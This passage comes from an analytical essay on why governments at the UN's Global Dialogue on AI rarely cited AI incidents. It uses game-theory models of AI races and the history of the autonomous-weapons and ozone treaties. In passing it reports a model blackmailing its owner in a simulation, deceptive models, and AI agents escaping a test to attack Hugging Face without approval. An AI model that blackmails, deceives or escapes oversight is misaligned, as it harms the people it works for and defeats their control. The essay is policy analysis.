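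0.9^29 ≈ 4.7%

So governments probably rarely cite incidents, at least in speeches like these. The result is weaker evidence of what the speakers knew, because each country had only three minutes, or five for heads of government and groups, before the organisers cut off the microphone. Congo's foreign minister lost the end of his speech this way.

The transcripts also contain errors. Speech-recognition software produced them, and the UN warns that they are not official records. For many speeches, the software transcribed an interpreter, who could have changed a phrase about losing control. The software misspelled many names and turned "sycophantic" into "psychophantic", but it is unlikely to have omitted an entire account of an incident.

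Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems on 16 July, nine days after the Dialogue ended, so nobody in Geneva could have mentioned it. But the blackmail simulation was a year old by then, and Mythos Preview had dominated a meeting of finance ministers three months earlier.

### The session on safety

Delegates had a better opportunity to raise a case on the second morning, when the session on safe, secure and trustworthy AI ran for almost three hours. Ten states spoke from the floor, and according to the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, none of them discussed an AI system escaping human control. The chairs called at least six other countries, including Austria and Iran, but their representatives did not come forward.

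Several states asked for human oversight, by which they meant human control over decisions about individuals. Brazil wanted people to keep the final say over decisions about jobs, credit and health care, and Bangladesh and Lithuania made similar requests. A bank can meet such a requirement by having an employee approve each loan. That kind of oversight would not have stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they acted without requesting approval.

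France came closest to citing a specific case. Its delegate said that companies were withdrawing AI models from the market because they were too dangerous for anyone to have. This was probably a reference to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had never put on the general market. If so, France got the details wrong but drew a sensible conclusion, that independent experts should evaluate models before release. The live interpretation from French may account for some of the error.

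Latvia's delegate said that Latvian developers collecting data for a European language model had to remove millions of articles planted by a disinformation network, and that there was no channel for warning others. Like Pakistan's example in the Security Council, this specific case came from the country's own experience.

The speakers who raised loss of control came from outside governments. The lead writer of the International AI Safety Report named Mythos and said it was urgent to make sure that people can correct or stop AI agents that behave badly. Concordia AI warned that an agent can cause severe harm before anyone has time to intervene. The Universal Postal Union, the UN agency that coordinates international mail, also raised the issue, and seems to have read the Panel's report more closely than most ministries. Its representative repeated the Panel's finding that nobody can guarantee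 autonomous agents will follow instructions, and applied it to parcels, where an automated decision by one country's customs affects everyone further along the delivery chain.

### Support for sharing incidents

One idea from the session, common incident reporting, would help with dangerous AI behaviour. Costa Rica's minister, who co-chaired the session, proposed that governments agree on shared terms and compatible incident reports before the Dialogue meets again. Latvia wanted common rules for reporting incidents. An adviser from the United Arab Emirates explained that these rules matter because companies have no legal duty to report a failure across borders, so the same failure can happen again elsewhere before regulators hear of the first one. Cambodia had also asked for cooperation on monitoring incidents the day before.

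Governments supported a system for sharing incidents without describing any. This may be a strength of the proposal, because a state can want to hear about failures without deciding which ones are serious or accusing the country where they happened. Defining an incident will be harder, as the United States and China have found with their own channel. Drafters will then need someone who knows the cases well enough to say which ones the definition covers.

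### Ignorance or other priorities

Delegates may have ignored the best-known cases because they did not know them, or because they knew them and cared more about something else.

Baerbock's question and France's muddled example support the first explanation. But the ministers cannot have been completely ignorant, because Bengio had told the whole room about deceptive models shortly before they spoke. They had written their speeches beforehand, yet several still commented on the Panel's report. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries, said the report confirmed what developing countries had long been saying. It cited the findings on concentrated computing power and unequal access, but did not mention those on deception. Lesotho also welcomed the report and drew a lesson about inequality from it.

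These countries had the evidence and focused on the part that described their own situation. Uruguay called AI "first and foremost a development issue" for the group, and Indonesia's minister summed up her country's position as "capacity before compliance". These priorities are reasonable for a government whose citizens mostly cannot use the most advanced models and whose companies do not build them. Such a government could not stop an American or Chinese company from developing a dangerous system, but it might obtain training, cheaper computing power or a seat in the bodies that write standards.

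The choice of speakers had a similar effect. Many of the ministers were responsible for telecoms or digital services, so they talked about connections, skills and data centres. Finance ministers had taken up Mythos Preview for much the same reason.

Other priorities therefore explain the agenda better than ignorance does, but delegates may not have understood the risks they left out. No government statement in these sessions demonstrated the third level of awareness, which is knowing what a case does and does not show.

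The two explanations also overlap, because developing countries that ask for capacity partly want to be able to find out about dangers for themselves. Pakistan's delegate argued that a nation cannot trust what it cannot assess. Ressa told ministers that most of their countries could not yet test or audit AI systems. eTrade for all quotes Urvashi Aneja, founder of the Indian research group Digital Futures Lab, as saying that the lack of "oversight capacity" is among the least discussed AI divides. A fund that paid only for data centres would leave these governments as dependent as before on what companies tell them. Also paying for people who can evaluate models would make the governments better informed negotiators.

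The organisers invited every country to submit a full written statement, which was not subject to the three-minute limit on speeches. If those statements also lack cases, the time limit was not the reason the speeches lacked them.

### Training for diplomats and officials

The head of UNESCO, the UN agency for education and culture, told the Dialogue that more than 50,000 civil servants and court officials in 192 countries had already taken part in its AI training programmes. Kenya is using a course from UNESCO and the University of Oxford to train 20,000 public officers by 2027.

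On the second day, UN agencies also presented an expanded online directory, the UN AI Resource Hub, with a page where member states can find courses and fellowships. Maria Gabriel of UNESCO said that tools and research products were the most common entries, with about 500 of each. There were only 152 training entries and reports on results combined. Of 623 initiatives, 87 involved more than one UN body.

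These totals measure activity, not whether a diplomat who finishes a course can tell a staged test from a real attack. An official can learn to use AI well without hearing how it fails. One additional hour of training would be enough to explain what the blackmail simulation and the Hugging Face attack do and do not prove. The UN could ask participants a few questions before and after that hour, which would also produce evidence about diplomats' knowledge that no survey has collected.

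### The call for red lines

Before the Geneva meeting, campaigners had tried to get governments to discuss specific prohibitions. In September 2025, as leaders gathered for the General Assembly, Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines, an open letter urging governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do. More than 200 prominent people signed it, including Bengio, several Nobel laureates and former heads of state. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who runs the French Center for AI Safety, was one of the main organisers.

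The organisers left out the word "extinction" so that leaders would sign. The letter instead warned of engineered pandemics, mass unemployment and human rights violations, among other dangers. ControlAI faced the same problem in Britain and mentioned extinction only as something that scientists and company heads had said. Both campaigns gained signatures by making their texts easier to accept, so the signatures are weaker evidence of what the signatories believe.

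Critics complained that a letter calling for red lines did not include any. The organisers replied that governments should choose the lines, and that the letter was meant to start that negotiation. They gave examples separately, such as bans on AI systems launching nuclear weapons or copying themselves without permission.

Their reply makes sense as a way to build a coalition. Two hundred people who agree that some things should be off limits might never agree on a list, and former presidents are not the right people to draft one. But the reply left the hardest part of the work to delegates, who showed little sign in Geneva of knowing the cases they would need. The attack on Hugging Face shows how much the wording matters. It would have fallen under a ban on unauthorised cyberattacks by AI but not under a ban on self-copying. Even with the first ban, drafters would have to decide whether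 OpenAI broke it by running a test that got out of control.

At the Dialogue, Guterres used the phrase "red lines" about human rights, Yi Zeng said that AI development needs them, and Concordia AI wanted every country to have a say in them. None of the 29 government speakers on the first day used the phrase. With less than four weeks of 2026 left, governments have not reached the agreement that the letter asked for.

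Segerie has also remarked that the Secretary-General knows little about AI. This is one campaigner's impression, and Guterres has raised the subject at the UN since 2017. His July speech does not settle how much he knows, because staff help write such speeches. The speech dealt well with who controls AI and whom it might harm, but had less on how an AI system comes to act against the people who built it. Limited knowledge of this may not hamper a Secretary-General much, because his main power is to put subjects in front of governments. He can do that with a general understanding and good advisers, but the negotiators who take up the subject need to know more.

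### A framework within a year

Guterres used that power again on 23 November 2026, when he called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). He was asking for more than the Dialogue had produced. Its two days in Geneva ended with a non-binding summary by the co-chairs, which CADE describes as covering digital divides, capacity, human rights, children and cooperation.

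The next Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, falls about halfway through the year Guterres has allowed. It will again last no more than two days. The United States still rejects global governance of AI, and many developing countries will want money and training before they accept new duties. Guterres will not be there as Secretary-General to press them, because his term ends on 31 December.

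## When knowledge of a danger makes agreement more or less likely

A state's interests depend partly on what its leaders know, so ignorance and conflicting interests can overlap as explanations for the lack of a treaty. A government that thinks advanced AI is fairly safe will want different things from one that sees a one-in-five chance of catastrophe, even if the two are alike in every other way. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show when better knowledge would make two such governments more likely to agree and when it would make them less likely to.

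### A two-state game

Two states each choose to restrain their AI development or to race. If both restrain, each scores 0. A state that races alone gains an advantage, g. Any race brings a catastrophe with probability p, which costs both states L. A second racer adds 2 percentage points to that probability and cancels the first one's advantage. A state that restrains while the other races also loses d by falling behind. The expected results for one state are:

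- Racing alone: g − pL
- Restraining while the other races: −d − pL
- Both racing: −(p + 0.02)L

Here p is the probability that leaders perceive, which may differ from the true one. With L = 100 and d = 5, three cases give these results:

| Case | Both restrain | It races alone | Only the other races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 5%, g = 10 | 0 | 5 | −10 | −7 |
| p = 20%, g = 10 | 0 | −10 | −25 | −22 |
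| p = 20%, g = 30 | 0 | 10 | −25 | −22 |

When leaders put the risk at 5%, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. A state that races scores 5 instead of 0 if its rival holds back, and −7 instead of −10 if its rival races too. The result is a prisoner's dilemma in which both states race and end up at −7, although both would have preferred 0.

Now suppose that briefings convince both governments that the risk is 20%. Racing against a restrained rival gives −10, so a state that expects restraint does best to restrain too, and an agreement could hold. But a state that expects its rival to race still does better by racing, at −22 instead of −25. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both stable. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) calls this a trust dilemma and argues that the race to superintelligence is one.

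Knowing the danger does not stop a state from racing once a rival has started, because the state then faces a 20% risk whether or not it joins in. Joining adds only 2 percentage points to that risk, a loss of 2 for the state, and avoids a loss of 5 from falling behind.

In the third case, leaders have also learned how powerful AI is, so g rises to 30. Racing alone now gives 10, so racing is again the better choice even though everyone believes in the danger. Mutual restraint is stable only if pL is greater than g, which requires a perceived risk above 10% when g is 10 and above 30% when g is 30.

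Different risk examples could therefore have opposite effects. The blackmail simulation probably raises p without raising g much, because no government wants a model that blackmails its owner. Mythos Preview raises both, and many members of Congress have responded to dangerous capabilities by worrying that China would get them first.

The numbers are invented, and the game leaves out much of what makes diplomacy hard. It assumes that the states are identical, perceive the same risk, choose once and at the same time, and care only about the average result. It also treats each state as a single person and assumes that mutual restraint removes the danger completely. The outcome depends on a second racer adding only 2 points. If it added more than 5, restraint would be the better choice even against a rival that raced.

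### Models of AI races between states

Researchers have found a similar switch in more elaborate models. In a RAND report, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, had two countries choose between normal and accelerated development. The first to reach AGI gets A, the second gets B, and acceleration by either one costs both of them c. Countries moving at the same speed have equal chances of being first. If only one accelerates, the careful country's chance falls to x. Accelerating against a careful rival pays if:

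(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 30%, the left side is 0.2 × 80 = 16. Countries that expect to lose less than 16 from acceleration will race, and those that expect to lose more could agree not to.

The researchers also let countries choose again in each round until one reaches AGI. Countries may then still hold back even if the prize outweighs the danger, provided that careful development benefits them more in the meantime and AGI is unlikely to arrive soon. In that situation, leaders who learn that AGI is close have less reason to hold back. In another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) likewise found that shared existential risks could create conditions for cooperation.

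*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, calculates that the worse a catastrophe would be, the lower the perceived risk needed to make an agreement possible. The perceived risk must be above 10% if catastrophe is 9 times as bad as winning is good, but only above 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, assumed that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and measured the cost of losing control against the value of winning safely. For two equally advanced states in a winner-takes-all race, with little uncertainty about the technology, their formulas give:

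| Cost of losing control, as a multiple of the value of winning | Result |
|---|---|
| Below about 1.6 | Both race |
| About 1.6 to 8.9 | Both pause if each trusts the other to, otherwise both race |
| Above about 8.9 | Both pause, whatever they expect of the other |

In this model, oddly, a state that "pauses" can still win, and the last row depends on this. Under these settings, a pausing state has an 18% chance of beating a racing rival. Pausing in this sense is more like developing AI carefully than stopping, so the model probably makes a real moratorium look more attractive than it would be.

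When one state is ahead, the same information affects the two states differently. If the leader has an 88% chance of winning when both make the same choice, it would pause once losing control looked about 1.4 times as bad as winning is good, even if its rival kept racing. The state behind would keep racing until that ratio reached about 3.6. Convincing only the leading state of the danger could therefore make it pause while the other continues to race.

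Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost is rising, citing open letters, opinion polls, President Biden's executive order and the Bletchley Park summit. These examples are weak evidence about today's leaders, since Trump revoked the order and has called warnings of catastrophe a hoax. Two of the researchers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence.

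These models may also misrepresent how leaders compare defeat with destruction. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) acknowledges that a similar model treats the two as equally bad, whereas states would probably rather be conquered by people than destroyed by AI. That preference could make racing more tempting, particularly when the perceived risk is low.

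### Why more alarm could speed up a race

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even an enormous shared danger would not stop a race. In Tan's model the race has already begun, and each player chooses between deploying AGI first and letting its rival do so. If the system is misaligned, both suffer equally, whoever deployed it. The harm from a catastrophe therefore does not affect the choice, just as the 20% risk does not affect a state's choice in the two-state game once its rival is racing.

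Tan's disagreement with Abraham and colleagues is largely about timing. Abraham and colleagues model the decision before a race starts, when both countries can still choose restraint, while Tan models the decision once leaders take the rival's acceleration for granted. On this reading, a warning does more good while leaders still believe the other side might hold back.

Alarm can even speed up the race if each side thinks it is the more careful one. Suppose American leaders believe that an American system would turn out safe 80% of the time and a Chinese one 60%. If a catastrophe would cost them 100, getting there first is worth an extra:

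100 × (0.8 − 0.6) = 20

If a briefing convinces them that the loss would be 200, the extra incentive doubles to 40. Scott Bessent reasoned similarly in November when he called leading American laboratories the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Chinese leaders could likewise see their own laboratories as the best defence against dangerous American models.

Tan also predicts that "warning shots", meaning accidents short of total disaster, will not slow the race unless governments respond by changing its incentives, for example by penalizing unsafe deployment or guaranteeing the loser a share of the winner's gains. The Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI called a warning shot, partly fits the prediction. It has not led to any international limit on AI development, though less than five months have passed. But OpenAI held back its largest planned training run, so a warning can slow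 at least one competitor for a while.

### Each side knowing that the other knows

Briefing both governments separately might not be enough. Suppose the United States puts the risk at 20% but thinks China still puts it at 5%. In the two-state game, a state that believes the risk is 5% races whatever the other state does. American leaders would therefore expect China to race, and their best response would be to race too.

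China's leaders may have received the same briefing. But if they think the Americans consider them ignorant, they will expect the Americans to race and will race too, even though both governments know about the danger.

Restraint is much easier when the danger is common knowledge, meaning that each side knows about it, knows that the other knows, knows that the other knows this, and so on. A public presentation to both governments can create common knowledge, which even an accurate secret intelligence briefing cannot do. This is a good argument for sessions like the Scientific Panel's in Geneva, though they do less for an agreement between Trump and Xi, who would need to hear the same evidence together or say publicly that they accept it.

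Trump's "hoax" remark matters here whatever he privately believes, because Chinese officials have to plan for the possibility that he meant it.

Abraham and colleagues conclude that incentives will favour acceleration until countries can coordinate based on common knowledge of the risks. But their model assumes that the two countries already have the same information and perceptions, so it cannot show how countries would reach that common knowledge.

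Greater awareness does reduce the amount of trust required. If a state thinks the other will restrain with probability r, restraining is the better choice in the two-state game when:

r × (pL − g) > (1 − r) × (d − 0.02L)

With g = 10 and a perceived risk of 11%, r has to be above 75%. At a perceived risk of 20%, r only has to be above 23%. A government that takes the danger seriously can accept a fair amount of doubt about its rival, but not near certainty that the rival will race.

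### Verifying restraint

Common knowledge of the danger still leaves mutual racing as a stable outcome, so each state needs some way to check what the other is doing. Verification can even rescue an agreement when leaders have learned how valuable AI is. In the third case of the two-state game, a state gains 10 by racing while the other keeps its promise. Suppose the other detects this with probability q, early enough to start racing too and leave both at −22. Cheating is then worth, on average:

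10 × (1 − q) − 22 × q

This falls below zero once q passes 31%, so inspectors who caught one cheat in three would be enough, if they caught it in time. The threat to respond is believable because a state that knows the other is racing does better by racing too.

The longer an agreement lasts, the harder it is to catch a cheat in time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind, in which AI development stops but computing power keeps growing. A follower that secretly resumed work at the start would need 12 months to reach the leader's level, but two years later it would need less than six. Because the leader has less time to respond as the pause goes on, monitoring has to become more intensive, and eventually it costs more than the agreement is worth.

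| Conditions in Gan's example | How long the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| Basic version | 18.9 months |
| Both countries also do verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It cannot start |

Gan took the inputs from a hypothetical scenario, so the direction of the changes is more informative than the number of months. Still, the five-year pause proposed by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would need much better terms than those in the table.

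AI is also harder to inspect than conventional weapons. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI cannot be counted as easily as planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. Even a successful inspection can be destabilising. Tan warns that a state that discovers its rival is about to win the race might rush out an unsafe system.

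### Information about rivals

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives another reason for caution about what inspections reveal. It models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and the probability that its AI causes a disaster is 1 minus the team's safety level.

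The danger depends on what the teams know. For two teams, the formulas in the paper give these probabilities of disaster:

| Situation | Teams know no one's capability | Each knows only its own | Each knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival's success is as bad as a disaster, capability varies widely | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Rival's success is half as bad, capability varies little | 50% | 78% | 67% |

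In the first row, capability can vary twice as much as safety, and in the second only half as much. In both rows, teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability. They then set their precautions for an average contest, whereas a team that knows it has a close rival will cut its precautions to stay ahead. Once teams know their own capability, also learning their rival's increases the risk in the first row and reduces it in the second.

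*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, a later paper by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, describes how revealing rivals' capabilities leads states to compete less if they discover that those capabilities are far apart, and harder if they are close.

This does not justify keeping leaders ignorant of the danger. The teams in the 2013 model already know exactly how risky it is to neglect safety, and the information that can harm them is about capability. In practice, leaders often learn about danger and capability together. Anthropic could not warn governments about Mythos Preview without telling them how capable American AI had become. Inspectors checking a pause would face a similar difficulty, so it might be better for them to report only whether a country had broken the limit, not how close it was to the frontier.

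### Not knowing where the danger begins

Negotiators may also agree that a danger is real without knowing how close they can safely get to it. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested the effect of this uncertainty on 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany. They had climate talks in mind but did not tell the students this.

The students played in groups of ten. Each could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 each and another ten at €1 each, and every chip paid €0.05 to each group member. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, every member lost €15. Before buying, students proposed a group target and pledged an individual amount, but neither was binding.

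Some groups knew the threshold was 150. The researchers told the others only that it lay between 100 and 200, with every value equally likely, and spun a wheel to choose it after the students had bought their chips.

| Result | Threshold known | Threshold uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that avoided the loss | 18 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Average chips bought per group | 151 to 156 | 77 to 80 |
| Students who bought fewer chips than they had pledged | 2% | 75 to 82% |

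Uncertainty changed what each student stood to gain. With a known threshold, a student whose group was one chip short could spend €1 to save €15. With an uncertain one, an extra chip above 100 reduced the chance of the loss by only one percentage point. For the buyer this was worth:

0.01 × €15 + €0.05 = €0.20

The group gained €2 from each €1 chip, but the student who bought it lost €0.80. Students who faced an uncertain threshold proposed higher targets than the others but bought only about half of what they had pledged. Governments that sign ambitious declarations on AI and do little afterwards may be in the same position.

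Uncertainty about the size of the loss, by contrast, had no significant effect. When the loss could be anything from €10 to €20 but the threshold was known, all ten groups avoided it. If AI negotiations work the same way, leaders could disagree about how bad a catastrophe would be and still cooperate, but would struggle if nobody could tell them which systems were too dangerous to build. Risk examples rarely show which systems those are. The Hugging Face attack proved that AI agents can break out of a test, but it did not show how much more capable they would have to be before nobody could stop them.

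Cooperation can succeed while some uncertainty about the threshold remains. In a follow-up experiment, reported in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg found that cooperation succeeded when the range of possible thresholds was narrow and failed when it was wide. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, a review of this research, finds that even an uncertain threshold produces more cooperation than no threshold. Research that narrowed the range for AI might therefore help negotiators more than another alarming incident would.

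The comparison with AI has limits. A student who held back could gain only the price of the chips, whereas a state that breaks an AI agreement might gain power over its rivals. But each student had to trust nine others, and an agreement on the most advanced AI might start with just two states.

### Leaders who do not calculate

The strongest objection to all these models is that they leave out motives that influence real leaders. A president may dread being responsible for a catastrophe, want to keep a promise, or come to trust a rival after several meetings. The models could therefore underestimate how much awareness would help.

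The Magdeburg students give this reply some support. Theory predicted that they would buy nothing when the threshold was uncertain, but they bought nearly 80 chips per group. For leaders, Rendall and colleagues cite the strategist Kenneth Payne, who argues that during the Cuban missile crisis an AI programmed to assume rational opponents might have made mistakes that American and Soviet officials avoided. If Payne is right, human judgement protected the world better than strict calculation would have, though this is only one interpretation of a single crisis.

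But leaders who calculate less are not always more cautious. Pride and distrust can make them race when calculation would favour restraint, and Roussel and colleagues note that elections push governments towards short-term decisions. A commenter on the LessWrong post pointed out that superintelligence might save an individual leader from ageing and death, a temptation unrelated to the national interest.

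Some leaders also reason much like the players in the models. JD Vance's worry that China might not join a pause, for example, is the problem in the second case of the two-state game.

The students' generosity had a limit as well. When the threshold was uncertain, they most often bought all ten cheap chips and none of the expensive ones. Goodwill between governments may similarly be enough for measures that require little sacrifice, such as reporting AI incidents to each other, long before it is enough for a pause.

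## Whether informed negotiators reached binding rules on weapons, ozone and climate

Past talks provide a check on what game theory suggests well-informed governments would do. Diplomats have negotiated over several dangers that they understood much better than most of them understand AI today. If ignorance is the main obstacle to binding agreements, most of those talks should have succeeded.

### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

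After a person switches on an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without anyone approving the strike. Such weapons already exist for narrow purposes. *Stepping back from the brink* (Sauer, 2021) gives the example of Israel's Harpy, which loiters over an area and attacks sources of radar signals.

In 2013 Christof Heyns, a UN human rights investigator, called for national moratoriums on lethal autonomous weapons. Later that year the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts mines, incendiary weapons and others, agreed to hold expert meetings. They chose a forum that works by consensus, so a single country can block any decision. According to Carnegie Council's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, the consensus rule was clearly important to member states.

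Experts briefed delegates on autonomous weapons from 2014 to 2016, and a formal group of governmental experts then took over. In 2019 the group adopted 11 principles, including that the laws of war apply to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for using them. From 2024 its Dutch chair compiled a "rolling text" of the points on which delegates provisionally agreed. It covered how to define the weapons, which ones to prohibit and what precautions to require for the rest. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) reports that by 2026 the experts had reached consensus on the elements of a possible agreement but had not decided whether it would be binding.

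The treaty's members met in Geneva in November to decide what to do with this work. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed opening negotiations on rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Russia held up the first day by objecting to the agenda. The United States then proposed spending five years on optional guidelines, according to KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026).

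At about 4:30 a.m. on Saturday 21 November, the delegates announced a compromise. They would spend two years developing an agreement, and the experts would recommend whether to make it binding. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) describes negotiators arguing for hours that night over a few words. Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

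These delegates had just received a set of elements that their own experts had agreed on. More briefing on robotics would not have settled whether to write "negotiate" or "develop", because the dispute was about how far governments were willing to commit.

### Technical confusion and national interest

Some of the earlier delay did come from confusion. Sauer writes that delegates struggled with definitions for the first two to three years of the talks. They had to separate autonomous weapons from remotely piloted drones, and many thought they needed a precise category, as they'd had for landmines. Sauer considers this search misguided because almost any weapon can have autonomous functions, and an inspector cannot see them from the outside. Negotiators needed to agree on which decisions a human must make, but they did not yet have the diplomatic language to discuss this.

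If confusion accounts for the whole of those first three years, it explains less than a quarter of the delay:

3 / 13 ≈ 23%

Even that may be too generous, since Sauer also notes that some participants complained about the missing definition on purpose, to justify going slowly.

RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, reported that delegates were still divided in September 2025, after more than a decade of talks, over what counts as an autonomous weapon and how to keep humans in control. The division may reflect confusion, but governments also have a stake in the definition because it determines whose weapons the rules will cover. Early in the talks, some governments wanted to call defensive guns such as the Phalanx "automatic", which would have kept them out of the discussion. Engineers recognise no clear line between "automatic" and "autonomous", but a government can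 understand the technology well and still take that position.

RSIS also doubted that the experts would reach consensus in 2026, and warned that binding negotiations might not follow even if they did. Within a year the experts had reached consensus, but binding negotiations had not followed. More discussion had helped with the content of an agreement but had done little to make it legally binding.

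The best evidence on what negotiators privately think comes from Blanchard and Goussac (2025), in *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. They confidentially interviewed representatives of states from all five UN regional groups, and blamed the lack of progress in the autonomous weapons talks on weak political will and leadership, not on too little common ground. The Dutch, Swedish and Swiss foreign ministries paid for the study, and Dutch and Swiss diplomats have chaired parts of the talks, so the sponsors had some reason to welcome a favourable view of the forum.

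The interviews show some of the reasons for "political will", a term that explains little by itself. Some states did not want to accept tighter limits than their present or future enemies did. A country's position also depended on which ministry led on the subject. Foreign ministries tended to stress humanitarian risks, while defence ministries tended to stress the weapons' military uses. Two officials from the same government could therefore read the same briefing and recommend opposite policies.

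Blanchard and Goussac also found that officials weighed many more considerations in private than they mentioned in meetings, partly because speeches had time limits, as at the Global Dialogue.

Alexander Kmentt, who runs the Austrian foreign ministry's disarmament department and wants a treaty, calls the procedural barriers "excuses for political choices" in *Geopolitics and the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025). He also writes that governments generally agree on the need for rules but fear that competitors would ignore them, which is the trust problem from the two-state game.

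Votes in the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto, show how little the balance of opinion has moved:

| Year | States in favour | What the resolution asked for |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | A report by the Secretary-General |
| 2024 | 166 | Informal consultations |
| 2026 (committee vote) | 163 | Negotiation of an agreement |

Support held steady as the request became more demanding, which is some progress, but the most heavily armed states were not persuaded. Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025) reports that only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against the 2024 resolution, with 15 abstentions. Human Rights Watch also accuses India, Israel, Russia and the United States of repeatedly blocking treaty talks in Geneva.

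The consensus rule makes blocking easy, but does not explain why a country would want to. In 1995 the same forum, under the same rule, banned lasers designed to blind people, before any army had used them on a battlefield. Sauer explains that blinding lasers were an exotic weapon that militaries could give up without losing much. Autonomy is much more useful to them because it lets one operator direct many machines, needs no radio link that an enemy could jam, and removes the delay while a distant human decides.

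Governments may have misjudged their own interests. Kmentt doubts that weapons beyond human control offer any military advantage, and Sauer argues that the technology will spread quickly and make wars between great powers harder to contain. If they are right, the American and Russian governments have failed to understand something important, even though their diplomats have heard such arguments for years.

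Some officials Blanchard and Goussac interviewed thought only a high-profile disaster would change minds. They cited cluster bombs, which Israel dropped on Lebanon in 2006 and many states banned by treaty two years later. This supports the idea that a vivid case can speed up an agreement. But the United States, Russia, China and Israel never joined the treaty, so the case had the least effect on the states with the most to give up.

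Governments have known for decades what landmines do to civilians. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland accepted a binding ban on anti-personnel mines but have since announced that they are leaving it, citing their security. They still knew about the harm, but the threat from Russia had made it more dangerous for them to give up mines.

### Two explanations of the Montreal Protocol

The ozone talks are the best-known case of expert knowledge leading to strict rules. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and aerosol sprays, were destroying the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light. Thirteen years later, in September 1987, governments agreed in Montreal to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. In 1990 they agreed to phase out these CFCs completely, and every UN member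 eventually joined the agreement.

The political scientist Peter Haas credits an "epistemic community" with helping to bring about cuts in chlorofluorocarbons. He uses the term for a network of experts who share basic values, beliefs about what causes a problem, standards for judging evidence, and a preferred policy. *Banning Chlorofluorocarbons* (1992) describes a network of atmospheric scientists and officials, many of them in American agencies and the UN's environment programme, who helped write the American position and then promoted it abroad. Governments in which the network had less influence were slower to accept cuts.

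A 45-minute briefing is a poor substitute for the involvement of Haas's experts, who held government posts, took part in the talks and worked on the subject for years.

Detlef Sprinz and Tapani Vaahtoranta offered a rival account in *The Interest-Based Explanation of International Environmental Policy* (1994), which predicts a government's position from how badly the pollution would hurt its country and how much it would cost to stop. The United States expected many skin cancers from a thinner ozone layer, and it had already made some of the cheapest cuts by banning most CFC sprays in 1978. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, endorsed international limits in 1986. American companies preferred international rules, which would also bind their European competitors, to domestic rules alone, and DuPont could hope to sell the substitutes.

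In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein compared official and academic estimates for the Montreal Protocol and the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. The estimates are for the United States, in billions of dollars.

| Agreement | Benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, if all parties complied | 3,575 | 21 |
| Montreal, if only the US acted | 1,373 | 21 |
| Kyoto, if all parties complied | 12 | 325 |
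| Kyoto, if only the US acted | about 0 | 325 |

By the estimates in the second row, cutting CFCs would have brought the United States benefits worth about 65 times the cost, even if no other country had followed. It did not have to trust other countries to act, so the trust problem that dominates models of AI races hardly arose. Under Kyoto, the United States would have lost money even if every other party had complied.

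But these figures do not refute Haas. The American government could estimate the cancers it would prevent only because atmospheric scientists had worked out how much ozone CFCs would destroy, so the "interest" in the table came partly from their knowledge. Cheap substitutes were not readily available in 1987 either. DuPont had cut back its research on them in the early 1980s, when regulation looked unlikely, and revived it when a treaty began to look possible.

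Haas's account does not explain Europe well. British and French officials could read the same papers as the Americans, but their chemical companies expected to lose more from cuts, and both governments resisted strict limits until late in the talks. In the United States, influential scientists and favourable costs pushed in the same direction, so the American case cannot show which mattered more. Most likely, governments learned from the science that they had something to gain, and low costs made it easy to act.

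Negotiators also acted on incomplete knowledge. British scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol before researchers had established that CFCs caused the hole.

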